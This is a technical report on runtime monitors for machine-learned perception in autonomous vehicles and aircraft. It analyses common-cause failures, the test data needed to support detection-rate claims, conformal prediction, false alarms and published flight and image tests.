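*F* is the failure rate of the operational channel, and *M* is the failure rate of anything it shares with the monitor, such as a sensor. Suppose the operational channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in 10 million hours. If both use a camera that fails undetectably once in a million hours, the total rate of undetected failures is about eleven times as high, and nearly all of them come from the camera.

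### Why an uncertainty estimate does not qualify

Suppose an ensemble flags 85% of missed pedestrians. Its developer knows that it fails to flag the other 15%, so it is certainly imperfect and *b* = 1. The theorem's bound is then *a* × 1 = *a*, the same as with no monitor, even though the ensemble may well be useful.

The monitor's code only compares a score with a threshold, so engineers might be able to prove it correct, but that wouldn't make the score right. The same is true of softmax confidence under ISO/PAS 8800. The fidelity of the monitored property is Littlewood and Rushby's term for the link between what a monitor checks and the event it is meant to detect. This fidelity varies from one demand to the next, so they measure it "as reliability, not perfection".

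Their example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. One of its monitors checked an electronic data bus for faulty data and treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible. The monitor worked as specified, but such a roll rate was a poor indicator of faulty data, because the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

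*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) relaxes the premise from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability too small to matter in practice. In the paper's example, a reactor protection system faces about 100 demands in its lifetime, so a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure. The ensemble's 15% is 1,500 times larger. A better ensemble would narrow the gap, but a car meets far more than 100 pedestrians, so the ensemble would need a failure probability well below 10⁻⁴.

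### Diversity and defence in depth

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold that engineers can't understand learned components well enough to assure them. They want conventional guards around those components, so that safety depends on the AI as little as possible.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems, meaning differently designed systems that do the same job, are generally more reliable than single ones. But they call it naive to multiply two failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ into 10⁻⁸, because nobody has a feasible way to validate the independence this requires. Diverse systems may still fail together on hard scenes. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any training set would have contained such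 a scene. If none did, training three networks instead of one might not have helped.

They propose using diversity for a more modest purpose. A nuclear plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that acts if the plant drifts towards its limits, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to support the full safety claim. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are disruptive and expensive.

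For a car, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a learned driving system, a second learned system that concentrates on safety, and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the driving system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The second learned system could detect an obstruction earlier than the brake would and change lanes. If the second system fails, the emergency brake would detect an unknown obstruction and stop the car hard, so the safety claim still holds as long as the brake works.

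An uncertainty monitor could fill that middle role, where a rough estimate of how many emergency stops it prevents would be enough. Its false alarms would still matter if they caused dangerous stops. It also needs a source of information about the world other than the driving system's list of objects. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safety check that uses the same list can't protect a pedestrian who isn't on it.

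Separate sensors don't guarantee enough independence either, because something has to combine their data. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between labels such as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" as it gave priority to different sensors, and it never determined her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now combine sensors in better ways, but that nobody knows how to assure the result.

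In the UK, NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) applies similar thinking to nuclear sites. The report, written for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes an example monitor architecture with recovery paths for faults and failures. According to the report, monitors must limit an AI system while keeping it both effective and safe. NCC Group recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. This is sensible for judging independence, because a study of the network alone wouldn't reveal a shared sensor or power supply. The report mostly assumes that the AI stops learning before deployment. If the AI kept learning, evidence that its errors differed from the monitor's could go out of date even if the monitor hadn't changed.

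### Three networks on a runway

The safety argument in the runway study by Paul and colleagues relies heavily on comparison between learned components. The FAA published the study in July 2026, but the authors work for General Electric's successor companies and the study is not FAA policy. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the centreline after touchdown. A failure could be catastrophic, so they assign the system to DAL A, a level EASA does not currently allow for learned components.

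Cameras on the nose and each wing feed three separate subsystems. Each subsystem has an input filter, which blocks images unlike the training data, and a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. Paul and colleagues recognise that the filter can't catch a wrong estimate from a normal image, because the subsystem has no information beyond its training data to check the estimate against. They therefore put that check downstream, in the flight management system, which compares all three results and must announce a failure if they all disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

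Comparing the three networks' outputs helps when one lens is dirty or one network makes an odd mistake. It doesn't help when the networks are wrong in the same way, because then they agree. The study's example requirements don't require the three networks to have different designs or training data. The one network the study examined had a squared error four to six times higher at night than in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. Three copies of it could drift off the centreline together in the dark, and the comparison would not detect the error.

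A satellite position or a radio beam would be a more independent reference than a third copy of the network. Paul and colleagues chose redundancy only as a simple illustration, and they say there are other ways to catch such errors. They leave open how to detect a model's failures at runtime and how to put a probability on them. A developer would need to do both to get rate credit.

### When perception has no simple check

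Everything so far favours a simple, conventional monitor on a separate sensor. Such a monitor often doesn't exist for perception, because a monitor that protects pedestrians has to detect them, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is difficult without machine learning.

Emergency braking is the obvious candidate, but its coverage is poor. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems had some effect against rear-end collisions and none against side-on collisions at junctions. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. Braking isn't the right response to all of those, and a guard that brakes late and hard is itself dangerous.

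Bloomfield and Rushby also give a decent counter-argument. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A guard might therefore need only to detect that something solid is in the way and choose between a few manoeuvres, without interpreting the scene. This is persuasive once the pedestrian at the kerb is in the road, but less so while she is still on the pavement, because a guard that braked for every upright object there would also brake for lamp posts.

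Developers can sometimes make the guard's task easier. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range sensing with speed control on a motorway. Another component would then have to recognise the conditions reliably and choose the right guard. Developers can also change the service. For example, a shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need sophisticated perception to avoid pedestrians, but the track may not go where passengers need to travel.

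Neither option is fully available to a robotaxi on an ordinary street. Its developer will probably end up with a learned monitor that shares some data, sensors or blind spots with the network, so the developer can't justify multiplying their separately measured failure rates. The developer can still test the two together and count how many of the network's misses the monitor flags, if there are enough misses to count.

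## How much test data does a claimed detection rate need?

A good network makes few errors, so a developer who tests it together with its monitor has to check a very large number of ordinary inputs to find enough errors to estimate the monitor's detection rate.

### From detection rate to residual rate

Suppose the car's network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor flags 90% of those misses in time. (The car's figures are invented, here and below.) The rate of unflagged misses, or residual rate, is then 0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0001, or one pedestrian in 10,000, before counting any failures of the fallback.

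The result depends on which errors the 90% describes. Suppose 80% of the misses are ordinary mistakes in scenes like those in the training data, and the monitor flags half of them. The other 20% involve unusual inputs, such as a carnival costume, and the monitor flags 90% of those. The overall detection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, and the residual rate is 4.2 in 10,000. An engineer who tested the monitor only on unusual inputs would report 90% and underestimate the residual rate by a factor of 4.2. Flagging every unusual input would raise the overall detection rate only to 60%.

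This mistake is easy to make with standard research tests. Ferreira and colleagues describe a common test in which researchers merge two image datasets with different labels and treat the second as unfamiliar. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a monitor catches the network's ordinary errors.

### How many errors the claim needs

Suppose the monitor flags every error in a test. A monitor with a true detection rate of 90% would flag *n* independent errors in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, the test needs enough errors to bring that probability down to 5%:

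0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

The developer therefore needs 29 errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) show in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that, at 95% confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed is about three divided by the tolerated failure rate.

| Claimed detection rate | Errors needed if the monitor flags all | Errors needed if it misses one | Pedestrians to label if it flags all |
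|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |

A monitor that detects 95% of errors would flag all 29 in a test only 23% of the time, so its developer should plan a larger test that allows some misses. The developer also has to fix the number of errors in advance, because adding more until the result looks good enough invalidates the 95% confidence level.

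FAME, the monitor in *Taming Silent Failures*, flagged 29 of 31 silent failures (93.5%) in simulated driving. If the failures were independent, that result supports claiming a detection rate of at least about 81% with 95% confidence.

The numbers in the last column of the table are large because nobody knows in advance which pedestrians the network will miss, so someone has to label every pedestrian. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling one frame at €0.775 to €22.50, using German wages from 2019. At one frame per pedestrian, labelling 299,000 pedestrians would cost between about €230,000 and €6.7 million. A second network could label the frames more cheaply, but it might miss the same people. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments on simple image tasks, the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.6.

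Testing in conditions where errors are common reduces the amount of data needed. If the network misses one pedestrian in 100 at dusk, collecting 299 errors takes about 29,900 pedestrians. But the result supports a claim about dusk only, and a developer who wants to claim a 99% detection rate separately in ten conditions needs 299 errors from each.

The developer could also skip the detection rate and count the pedestrians whom the network misses and the monitor doesn't flag. If there are none among 29,956 independent pedestrians, the residual rate is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This takes about as much data as claiming a 90% detection rate, and it avoids relying on a separate estimate of the network's own error rate. With only 29 misses in 29,000 pedestrians, that estimate would range from roughly 0.7 to 1.4 per 1,000, and the uncertainty would carry over into the residual rate.

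### What weakens the count

All these numbers assume independent errors. In one FAME scenario, low sun dazzled the camera and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. Those 12 errors had one cause, so they count as one event. A test with 299 missed frames in runs of 12 has only about 25 separate events. Even if the monitor flags every event, the test supports a detection rate of about 89%, not 99%.

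*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots about No Entry signs while they taxi. A network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the system reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and those misses are independent, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000. At the same miss rate, if the network finds a given sign either in all 12 images or in none, the system overlooks one in ten. Pai accepts the independence assumption for setting requirements but not for verifying that the system meets them, because successive images are correlated.

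How strongly errors repeat depends on their cause. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, rain disturbs each measurement separately, whereas a reflective car body causes the same error every time. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, keeping images ten metres apart would mean using about one frame in seven. But two such images can still show the same person in the same dark coat, so counting each pedestrian once is safer.

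Tuning on the test data also makes the count weaker evidence. Suppose engineers try 20 monitor designs, each with a true detection rate of 90%, on the same 29 errors. Each design has a 4.7% chance of flagging all 29. If the results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one design does, and the engineers may then report that design as proven. FAME's thresholds and time windows were tuned on both normal and difficult data. If that data included the test scenarios, the 93.5% is probably too high.

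Artificial faults are easy to create and help engineers find weaknesses, but they rarely match the mix of errors on the road. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most tests of monitors under changed conditions add artificial disturbances to test images. If a monitor flags all 299 errors that engineers caused by blurring images, the result supports a claimed 99% detection rate for errors caused by blur, but gives little information about errors involving dark coats. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a study in which several safety violations appeared in simulated driving but not in tests on stored data.

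### The price of false alarms and delay

A developer can raise any detection rate by making the monitor more sensitive. At ten frames a second, a monitor that flags 1% of acceptable frames produces 360 false flags an hour. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which tests monitors for vision-based landing, therefore reports both the share of dangerous images that a monitor catches and the share of safe images that it rejects.

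Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate sample. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 3.6% of scenarios. If each scenario lasted one minute, that limit would allow about two false alarms an hour. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, a developer needs about 300 hours without any.

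Engineers often suppress false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. If flags were independent, requiring three would reduce 360 false alarms an hour to about one every 28 hours. In practice, a reflection in a shop window can last for many frames, so the improvement will be smaller. Waiting also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds after the first flag, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that time.

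Late alarms reduce the detection rate. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 missed pedestrians, but ten of those alarms come too late for the car to stop. The effective detection rate is therefore 80%, and the residual rate doubles to 2 in 10,000.

In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction takes up 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. A longer series of images might give a more reliable result, but the aircraft could not then stop before the sign.

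### Why calibration is not enough

A well-calibrated uncertainty estimate can't replace these counts, because calibration is an average and can hide errors in particular conditions, as it did with the false reports at dusk in the first calibration example. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) found in *Beyond calibration* that modern vision and language networks give the same score to predictions with different chances of being right, especially on data unlike the training data.

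Suppose a car's monitor gives each of 1,000 scenes a 1% chance of a missed pedestrian, and the network misses someone in ten of them. The monitor's estimate is perfectly calibrated across those scenes. But if all ten show a person in a dark coat beside a parked van, and the network always misses such people, the real risk in that kind of scene is 100%.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit how often a monitor misses errors, even if its uncertainty scores are badly calibrated. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to collision warnings. For the car it would work like this:

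1. Collect *n* missed pedestrians that nobody used to design the monitor, and record the monitor's uncertainty score for each.
2. Choose the share α of misses that may go unflagged, and calculate *k* = α × (*n* + 1), rounded down.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the alarm threshold at the *k*th score.

The next missed pedestrian's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the earlier ones, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most *k* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is no more than α.

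With nine errors and α = 10%, *k* is 1 and the guarantee holds. For α = 1%, it takes 99 errors. Both counts are about a third of those in the table above, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the sets of errors the engineers might have collected, while the car uses the threshold from one particular set.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formula for how much the detection rate varies between sets. With nine errors, the threshold has a 39% chance of flagging less than 90% of future misses. With 29 errors and the threshold at the lowest score, the chance is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, the same as in the earlier calculation. A developer can therefore use the same 29 errors to set the threshold and to support the claim, provided they fixed the rule for setting it beforehand and tuned nothing else on those errors.

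Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) saw this spread in a test on tissue images, reported in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They aimed for sets of possible labels that contain the right one 90% of the time. With ten images for calibration, 19% of the calibration sets led to a rate below 85%, but with 200 images, none did.

The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Weather breaks this assumption, because a foggy morning produces a long run of foggy images. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set one threshold for an object detector so that it would miss at most 20% of objects across all weather conditions. The detector missed 25% in fog. With a threshold set on clear-day data, it missed 28% to 36% at night.

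Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, set alarm thresholds on half of a dataset and tested them on the other half. The alarms met the target of missing at most 5% of images overall but missed 8% to 9% of those that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire. In *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of surgical videos, the rate of false confirmations was 10% overall but 17% to 21% in videos on which experts disagreed.

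A developer can set a separate threshold for each known group, as Taylor and colleagues did for each weather condition. This brought the missed objects back within 20%, but with 1.6 to 117 false objects per image. Each group also needs its own calibration data, and the car has to recognise which group applies.

No method can extend this guarantee to every individual scene without further assumptions about the data. According to a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a method that guaranteed 90% coverage for each input, whatever the data, would have to include each possible answer, however absurd, at least 90% of the time. The theorem applies when no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, which reasonably describes camera images.

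Some errors also have no useful score. Sandireddy found that the detector proposed no candidate for some fires, so their score was zero and only an alarm on every image would have caught them. This helps explain why lowering the target for missed images from 5% to 1% raised the false alarm rate from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%. The car's monitor has the same problem when the network proposes no candidate for a pedestrian.

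Luo and colleagues add that the guarantee may satisfy a driver who rarely faces danger but not the operator of a large fleet. Each warning has a low chance of failing, but the failures can be correlated, so warnings could fail in many cars on the same foggy morning.

### Certifying one failure in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes statistical certificates for AI systems. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability, and the developer would then show that the system stays below it. This would stop developers from choosing their own pass mark, as they can under UL 4600.

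In Levy and Perl's example, an emergency braking system has to recognise pedestrians. The developer takes images that the network classifies correctly, adds disturbances such as glare or scratches on the lens, and estimates how often these would change the network's answer. The developer then averages the estimates and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, the bound applied earlier to the landing aid. The target is a failure probability of one in a billion, and Levy and Perl suggest 99% confidence. They note that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but don't do so themselves.

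Even if the estimated failure rate is zero, the margin itself must not exceed 10⁻⁹:

*n* ≥ ln(1 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

The zero-failure calculation used for the monitor needs far fewer:

*n* ≥ ln(1 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ images

The larger test is 500 million times the size of the smaller one. At 1,000 images a second, a computer would finish the smaller test in 53 days and the larger one in about 73 million years.

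Hoeffding's inequality is more practical for less extreme targets. Pai uses it to calculate that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within 1.2 percentage points. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses it to make a conformal guarantee hold for one fixed calibration set. Under that paper's condition, a 90% detection rate at 95% confidence would take 150 errors, compared with 29 in a zero-failure test, and a 99% rate would take almost 15,000, compared with 299. The gap widens because halving the tolerated failure rate quadruples the sample under Hoeffding's inequality but only doubles the zero-failure sample.

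Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative", so a tighter bound would improve their proposal, which also has other problems. Its target is a failure rate per hour, but the test gives a probability per image. At 36,000 images an hour, one failure in a billion images could mean one failure in about 28,000 hours. The proposal also estimates probabilities by fitting a normal distribution to the network's confidence scores. In tests on small networks, these estimates came within 1% of the exact values. If that means one percentage point, the error could be ten million times larger than the target.

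A better bound would also not change which images the test uses. The test starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out the pedestrian in the dark coat, whom the network misses even without added glare or scratches.

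## How well have monitors performed in tests that resemble what the standards ask?

Published tests of monitors are mostly small, and few measure everything a safety case would need. In one of the tests closest to EASA's guidance, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield in October 2022 as a stand-in for an air taxi about to land. A neural network checked camera images of the ground for people, because an air taxi must not land on anyone. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) describes the flights and relates the monitor to EASA's objectives.

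### Flight tests over mannequins

The researchers limited the network's ODD to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres a second, camera tilts of up to 10 degrees and a small area of the airfield. Simple programs check these limits using satellite positions, a terrain map and motion sensors, so this part of the monitor doesn't rely on the camera. Another part measures each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are) and compares the values with those of the training images.

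The drone made twelve flights, most of them over mannequins. On six flights, the researchers deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its reports were correct. In the images taken within the ODD, it found 87%, and 96% of its reports were correct.

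This is good evidence that the limits are in sensible places. It is weaker evidence about the monitor, because Torens and colleagues don't report what share of the network's errors the monitor flagged, though their figures allow a rough estimate. The network found about 349 mannequins and missed 335. If it found 87% of those within the ODD, the ODD contained at most about 401 mannequins, and the network missed at most 52 of them. The ODD check would therefore have rejected at least 84% of the misses.

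But that share depends on how often the researchers chose to fly outside the limits. On a normal approach within the limits, the ODD check never raises an alarm, and the network still misses about one mannequin in eight.

The height limit is also a problem because every air taxi that lands has to pass through the last 20 metres, where this network is outside its ODD. Torens and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the landing area several times before it continues, but someone could still walk onto the pad afterwards.

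On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. The edge measure separated the blurred images perfectly, since they all scored 0.01 or lower and the comparison images all scored 0.1 or higher. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a monitor without the edge measure would probably have missed the fault. One kind of blur on one flight is too little evidence to support a detection rate for lens faults in general.

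The fallback in this design is a pilot. When the monitor rejects an image, a warning light comes on, and a counter shows how many images it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The researchers had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, and they report no test of how quickly or well pilots react to the light.

EASA had studied such checks before it wrote its objectives. Its work with Daedalean produced two reports, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN) and a sequel. Torens and colleagues point to the sequel for its detailed treatment of out-of-distribution detection. The Concept Paper has since replaced both reports as guidance.

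### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The DLR monitor rejects images from unusual conditions. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much that strategy could achieve at best. They simulated a perfect detector of unusual images by giving it the right answers, then counted how many of a network's errors it would catch.

The tests used three collections of small images and two types of network. Each test mixed ordinary images with unusual ones, which showed new kinds of object, changed conditions such as blur, or adversarial attacks (small deliberate changes meant to fool the network). In most of the tests with new objects, a perfect detector of unusual images let through more than 7% of the network's errors. It let through more in the other tests. The errors it missed were on ordinary images, which it had to accept.

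Even the results for new objects make the detectors look better than they are, because a network always misnames a kind of object it hasn't learned, so each new object adds an error for the detector to catch. One of the networks was right on 93.7% of ordinary images. A perfect detector, which flags every new object and no ordinary images, would catch about 94% of that network's errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but only about 14% if one image in 100 showed a new object.

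The perfect detector also rejects correct outputs. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened the ordinary images, the network was still right on 80% of them. They argue that there is no objective point at which a brightened image becomes unusual, but anyone with a labelled test set can check whether an output is wrong. They therefore want researchers to test for "out-of-model-scope" inputs, the ones a particular network gets wrong, which will differ if the network is retrained.

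Later surveys support this view. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) found that some authors still equate "unusual" with "unsafe", although a robot trained under white ceilings may become very uncertain under a harmless black one. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods that adjust softmax confidence are promising for detecting new objects and changed conditions but seem worse at finding the network's actual errors.

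More elaborate scores haven't clearly solved the problem either. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several methods in which none was best for every dataset and network, but plain softmax confidence did best overall.

### Measuring what a monitor adds

A count of flagged errors still treats every error as equally dangerous. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that compare the whole system with and without its monitor:

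- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = mission performance without the monitor − mission performance with it

Each is an average over the situations the system may meet, weighted by how likely they are. The safety gain can be negative, for instance if a monitor causes dangerous stops more often than it prevents collisions. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the component without a monitor, so an assessor can easily check the figures.

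These measures suit the whole-vehicle acceptance criterion in ISO 21448 better than a detection rate does. To use them, developers must also write down how dangerous each error is. Guerin and colleagues warn that the results hold only for one network in one set of operating conditions.

Nobody can calculate the full measures for a car in city traffic, because that would require predicting everything that happens after each output. Researchers usually simplify them. An image scores 0 for safety if the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output, and 1 otherwise. This counts every rejected image as safe, which amounts to assuming that the fallback never fails.

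### Three monitors on runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026) applies the simplified measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images under a strict standard for how closely its box had to fit the runway.

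The researchers combined three monitors. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The second uses the DLR team's four image statistics and rejects images with extreme values. The third compares values inside the network with those it produced for correct detections in training. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out the training images the network got wrong, as this monitor does. In their experiments, this raised the average share of errors that one monitor flagged from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

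The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would flag about a fifth of the errors, so the ODD limits and the image statistics did hardly better than chance on this test. The monitor inside the network did about twice as well as chance. All three together flagged almost half of the errors, but they rejected so many good images that the accepted ones were only slightly more reliable than the full set.

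Checking an ODD limit reduces errors only if the component performs worse beyond it, which explains why the limits did poorly in the runway test but not in the DLR flights. The DLR network got much worse outside its limits, whereas the runway network was wrong on about 22% of the images outside its ODD and 20% of those inside.

The three monitors reduce the hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they reject 41% of all images, so safety also depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback fails after 5% of alarms, that adds about two percentage points, and the residual hazard rises to 12.5%.

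In another experiment, the researchers damaged the images with blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness, each at three strengths. The monitor based on image statistics now seemed to perform far better, flagging every error in six of the 15 tests, but in five of those six it did so by rejecting every image. That may be the right response to a badly blurred camera, provided it happens rarely. Under medium frosted-glass blur, however, the same monitor flagged only 16% of the errors.

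The monitor inside the network performed poorly on damaged images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor flagged 6% of those errors. This slightly qualifies the lesson from Guérin's work, because although wrong outputs are still the right thing to count, a simple check on the input can find some of them better than a monitor that depends on the failing network. The researchers recommend filtering out damaged images first and then checking the rest for errors. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

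### A monitor that explains its alarms

A monitor would be more useful in a safety case if each alarm came with a reason, because engineers could compare the reason with the component's known weaknesses. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built such a monitor for a network that detects objects in street images. It uses the weather, the type of road, the time of day and measures such as brightness and contrast to predict whether the network will miss an object.

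The monitor learns rules in fuzzy logic, which lets an image belong partly to a group. Each group has a typical image that an engineer can inspect. The monitor formed ten groups from 6,127 images in a public driving dataset and linked two of the groups to missed objects. One contained dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained images of city streets on overcast days.

Salvi and colleagues excluded the conditions typical of those two groups from the ODD and wrote a safety case for one hazard, a collision with a stopped car. They assumed a speed of 40 km/h and a stopped car every 500 metres, or 80 an hour. The estimated miss rate in the permitted conditions was 23%, which gives about 18 hazardous misses an hour.

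The figure is so high partly because it treats a miss in a single frame as a crash. In the paper's example, the car loses track of an object only after nine missed frames in a row, and crashes after five more. The assumption is cautious, but it produces a figure that no assessor could accept. A realistic estimate would need data on how often the network misses the same car in 14 consecutive frames.

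The monitor was then tested within the new ODD and flagged none of the hazardous misses. The published fractions imply that there were only about a dozen, but if they were independent, this result still rules out a detection rate above roughly 22% with 95% confidence. The monitor rejected only about 3% of good images.

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that their monitor increased safety more than comparable monitors did, while maintaining availability. For hazardous misses, their results support only the claim about availability. They attribute the lack of a safety gain to the ODD having already excluded the worst conditions. But a neural-network monitor flagged about 85% of the hazardous misses within the same ODD, so there were errors left to catch. It also rejected about 77% of the good images, which makes it little better than chance.

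The figures are also inconsistent. Across all missed objects, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. Small differences between the monitors are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

The explanations may be more useful before the car drives than while it drives. They helped the researchers find conditions to exclude, and an assessor can read the resulting limits. At runtime, two images with the same weather, road and lighting get nearly the same prediction, even if the network misses a car in only one of them.

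### The evidence that is usually missing

The table compares the three tests with what a developer would need for rate credit.

| Evidence | DLR flights | Runway images | Fuzzy-logic monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on the component's own errors | Not reported | 48% with all three monitors | None of about a dozen hazardous misses |
| False alarm rate | Not reported | 39% with all three monitors | About 3% |
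| Delay before the alarm | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Performance of the fallback | Pilot warning, not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Data from service | None; test flights only | None; synthetic images | None; public driving dataset |

None of the three tests used an ensemble or dropout sampling, the methods most people mean by uncertainty estimation. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses at runtime, but see a role for them in verification before release and in systems with low safety integrity levels.

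The gaps are typical of the field. Very few of the papers that Hodge and colleagues reviewed report how long a monitor takes to run, and even fewer consider the worst case. An average can be misleading because a monitor that usually takes 0.05 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5 would sometimes use more than a third of the 1.3 seconds available in the example of the pedestrian at dusk.

According to Ferreira and colleagues, monitors usually output a simple flag, and researchers seldom investigate what the system should do next. Torens and colleagues ask whether, after a monitor switches off a network because the aircraft has left the ODD, the system may switch it on again once the aircraft returns. Allowing this could make the system switch repeatedly between the network and its backup, but forbidding it could mean that one gust of wind that tilts the camera ends the network's use for that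 flight.

There are better examples, mostly in simulation. Ferreira and colleagues describe a project that combined four monitors with a network for steering an aircraft on the ground. In its tests, the monitoring system prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. These tests measured the network, the monitors and the fallback together, which is much closer to what a safety case needs. But the problem was also easier, because an aircraft on the ground can brake to a stop and an air taxi in flight cannot.

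Researchers also lack a common test. Ferreira and colleagues cite a benchmark in which several monitors did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. Large pretrained models make fair comparison harder. Some researchers now use them to detect unfamiliar objects, but Hodge and colleagues warn that such a model may have seen those objects in training. A test would then overstate how well the monitor handles objects it has never seen.

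None of the three tests reports that an authority or an independent assessor accepted the monitor as part of a safety case. Torens and colleagues discuss selected EASA objectives and say full compliance is outside the scope of their work. Salvi and colleagues leave the final judgment of their safety case to a human safety expert. The Daedalean use case in EASA's Concept Paper was only a partial trial of the guidance, so it isn't a precedent.
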